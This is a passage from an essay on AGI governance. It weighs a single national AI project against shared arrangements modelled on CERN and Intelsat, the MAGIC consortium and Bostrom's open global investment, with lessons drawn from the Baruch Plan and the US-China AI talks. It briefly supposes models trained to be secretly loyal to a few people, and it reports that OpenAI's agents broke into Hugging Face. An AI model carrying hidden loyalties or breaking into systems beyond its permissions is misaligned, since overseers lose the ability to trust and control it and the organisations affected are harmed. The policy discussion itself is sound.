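A single project makes it easier for a few people to keep exclusive access to the most capable models, because no competitor has models of similar ability. It also makes it easier to train a model to be secretly loyal to them, because few outside experts could detect this. Secrecy also weakens political supervision. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that Harry Truman, as vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project until Roosevelt died.

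Merging AI companies into a state project would remove their ability to refuse certain government uses of their models. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic could refuse to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans because it was a separate company with its own contract terms. The staff of a state project could object or resign, but the government would still have the model. Anthropic's refusal gave only limited protection, though, since the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers.

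Having several companies also means having several chief executives who might be tempted to attempt a coup. If each of five companies had a 1% chance of producing a successful coup, the total risk would be about 5%, and a single project would be safer if its own risk was below that. These numbers are invented, and there is no good way to estimate the real ones. Forethought's conclusion assumes that removing competitors adds more risk inside the surviving project than it removes by leaving fewer places where a coup could start. This seems likely if the project has access to the army and police as well as the best AI, but much less certain if Congress and the courts can inspect it.

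Davidson and colleagues recommend precautions that would help either way. Developers should train their models to refuse to assist a coup, whoever gives the order, and let outsiders check the models for secret loyalties. Governments should buy from more than one supplier and give the legislature and courts capable AI systems of their own. These protections would be much harder to add to a national project after it had succeeded.

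### Four ways to share a project

Countries that shared a project would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. But they would have to agree on who pays, who makes decisions, and what happens when a member wants to leave. The table compares a national project with four shared models. The CERN and Intelsat rows apply those organisations' rules to AI.

| Model | Who pays | Who votes | Who gets access | What stops a member leaving |
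|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One country's taxpayers, perhaps with private contractors | The government, and citizens only through elections | Whoever the government chooses | There are no other member states; companies stay because of contracts or compulsion |
| CERN for AI | Member states, in proportion to national income | One vote for each member state | Researchers from member states, with some published results | Loss of access; members may leave after giving notice |
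| Intelsat for AGI | Member states or their companies, in proportion to their shares | Mostly in proportion to investment, with some equal votes | Members and paying customers | Profits and dependence on the shared technology |
| Exclusive consortium | Member states together | Member states, under rules still to be agreed | Members share the benefits | A worldwide ban on advanced AI outside the consortium |
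| Open global investment | Private investors, pension funds and state-owned funds | Shareholders, with more votes for some classes of share | Customers, if the host government permits it | Investors may sell; legal protections discourage the host from seizing the company |

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, lets countries build machines that none of them would want to pay for alone. It publishes its results and does no military work. Members can leave, as Spain did in 1969 before rejoining in 1983. Spain's departure did little harm to the other members, because a country that leaves CERN cannot use what it has learned there to threaten them.

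The same rules would be risky for AI. Bostrom asks how a laboratory with staff from around the world could stop spies from stealing its models before they were safe. Publishing its results would expose its work even without spies. A CERN for AI might therefore have to restrict what researchers from some member states could see, which would remove much of those states' reason to join.

A shared project would also be hard to fund. CERN costs its members less than $2 billion a year, under a hundredth of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026. *CERN for AI* (2024), a report by Daan Juijn and colleagues, estimated that a European version would need €30–35 billion over its first three years. The closest thing to an attempt so far is the European Union's plan for AI gigafactories, which the European Commission compared to a CERN for AI. The plan's delays are fairly good evidence that governments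 spend slowly when many act together, but weak evidence about joint research, since the gigafactories are data centres for hire.

Intelsat, an international organisation based in Washington, built a worldwide network of communications satellites. When it began in 1964, the United States had the technology, and its representative, the company Comsat, held about 61% of the shares. Other countries gained more influence as they invested in the system and used it. Bostrom notes that votes mostly depended on investment and use, but that one governing body gave every country an equal vote.

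Intelsat's model works better than CERN's equal votes for a technology in which one country is ahead. The leading country gets money and customers without giving up control at the start, and its partners get a share that can grow. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar propose an American-led version for AGI. American allies would have bargaining power because the most advanced chips come from Taiwan and a single Dutch company makes the machines that print them.

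Intelsat did not prevent competition. The Soviet Union stayed outside and set up a rival, Intersputnik. Members had to consult Intelsat before using a separate international system, to avoid causing it serious economic harm. The United States was Intelsat's most powerful member and had helped create its monopoly, but in 1984 President Reagan declared that separate systems were in the American national interest, and private competitors followed. A rival satellite network only took some of Intelsat's customers, whereas a rival AGI project could restart the race.

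In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stricter arrangement, the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would support it together, share the benefits and enforce a ban on anyone else developing advanced AI. Companies could still build AI for narrower purposes.

If the ban held, the proposal would end the race, and a country that left would gain nothing because it could not legally build a replacement. But the proposal deliberately leaves aside the hardest questions, which are whether countries would agree to the ban and how they would enforce it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, and they expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on hardware that many people can buy. The consortium would therefore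 need increasingly intrusive inspections to keep its monopoly, and people who distrusted it would have no alternative.

### A company with worldwide shareholders

Bostrom's own proposal, which he calls open global investment, stays closest to the present system. One or more private companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy their shares. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to take them over. In the version with a single company, the government might also subsidise that company, hold back its competitors and let it buy them.

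The aim is to give influential people everywhere a reason to protect the company. A Chinese state fund with a stake in the leading American company would profit from its success and lose money by sabotaging it. Bostrom does not expect this to make China abandon its own projects, but it might make them smaller or less urgent. If the danger from racing became overwhelmingly clear, a country with a share in someone else's project might find it easier to stop its own.

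He also argues that worldwide shareholding would be fairer than a US national project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same amount and one when a single person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90–0.92 for worldwide share ownership. A project that only Americans owned, in equal shares, would have a coefficient of about 0.96.

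This shows that profits would be somewhat less unequal, but control might not be. In Bostrom's illustration, Class A shares carry one vote, Class B shares ten and Class C shares a thousand. Only citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI could buy the classes with more votes, and the company might give Class C shares to its founders and other important parties. If 90% of the shares were Class A, 9% Class B and 1% Class C, the Class C owners would have about 85% of the votes. A country that bought 20% of the company, the most that Bostrom suggests allowing, would have less than 2% of the votes if it held only Class A shares. He chose the numbers only to show how the classes work, and different ones would spread control more widely. But founders and governments would have good reasons to insist on similar numbers.

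Taxes would also favour the host, because the United States would normally collect corporate tax before foreign shareholders received anything and might tax their dividends too. Bostrom accepts that other countries might prefer an Intelsat arrangement for this reason.

The hardest promise to keep is the one not to seize the company. Bostrom suggests treaties, data centres in several countries, and remote switches that would shut the data centres down unless foreign governments sent regular messages. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed messages from at least four, at least six countries would have to stay silent to shut the company down. The American government would probably consider such switches a serious military weakness, so they are one of the less likely parts of the proposal.

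Share ownership would not guarantee access. When the United States barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models in June 2026, foreign shareholders kept their claim on the company's profits but could not use its best products. Bostrom expects governments to impose restrictions like this. He also accepts that ordinary regulation may be too slow during rapid progress, and that officials might have to work inside the company. With enough officials, the company would start to resemble a national project with foreign investors.

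Much of this model already exists, which is its great advantage. Anyone with access to the American stock market can buy shares in Alphabet, Meta or Anthropic, and Gulf states own parts of several developers. The model needs no treaty, and taxpayers don't have to provide hundreds of billions of dollars. But the founders of all three companies have special voting rights, so the public may get little control for its money.

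### What the Baruch Plan says about sharing a lead

A country with a lead has to decide when to give it up. In June 1946, the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. It offered to stop making atomic bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only after a new international agency's inspections and controls were working.

Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, and then discuss controls. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and accept limits on its research while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before they could check whether anyone was building more.

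The UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. Even if everyone had been completely honest, American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb, so the United States would have been the first to rearm if the system collapsed.

AI makes this harder in some ways. A country that hands over a model's weights cannot take them back if the agreement fails, and the recipient can copy them in minutes. Withholding the weights until everyone has accepted inspections would repeat Baruch's offer. A shared project could instead start with a new model that no member owned, but the country with the best researchers and chips would still recover fastest if the agreement failed.

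Inspectors would also have to distinguish forbidden work from ordinary business. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That might be true of a secret military programme in its own buildings, but today's frontier developers train their most advanced models on much the same kinds of chips they use to serve customers. Inspectors could count the chips and measure the electricity they use, but would need access to the companies' software to know what the chips were doing.

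Countries could begin by sharing methods of controlling AI, which would not give away the lead. Rendall and colleagues recommend this for the same reason that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent people from using nuclear weapons without permission. Neither country wanted the other to lose control of a bomb. The comparison is imperfect, because a better way to make a model follow instructions can also make it more useful to an army, while a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. Still, sharing control methods is far easier than sharing the model itself.

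### The American–Chinese dialogue

Talks between the United States and China are at this more modest stage. American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting about AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, but said it valued the American use of the other term. The two governments planned the next exchange for no later than November.

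A channel for reporting AI incidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding between the United States and China. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, China might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and the United States would need to explain quickly and credibly what had happened. The channel would work best if each side had already shown that it reported embarrassing accidents promptly.

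Neither a hotline nor a dialogue limits what a country may build. For a shared project, the two governments would have to agree on money, votes, inspections and the order in which each gives something up. In late September, Trump was still promising that he would never "stifle" American AI.
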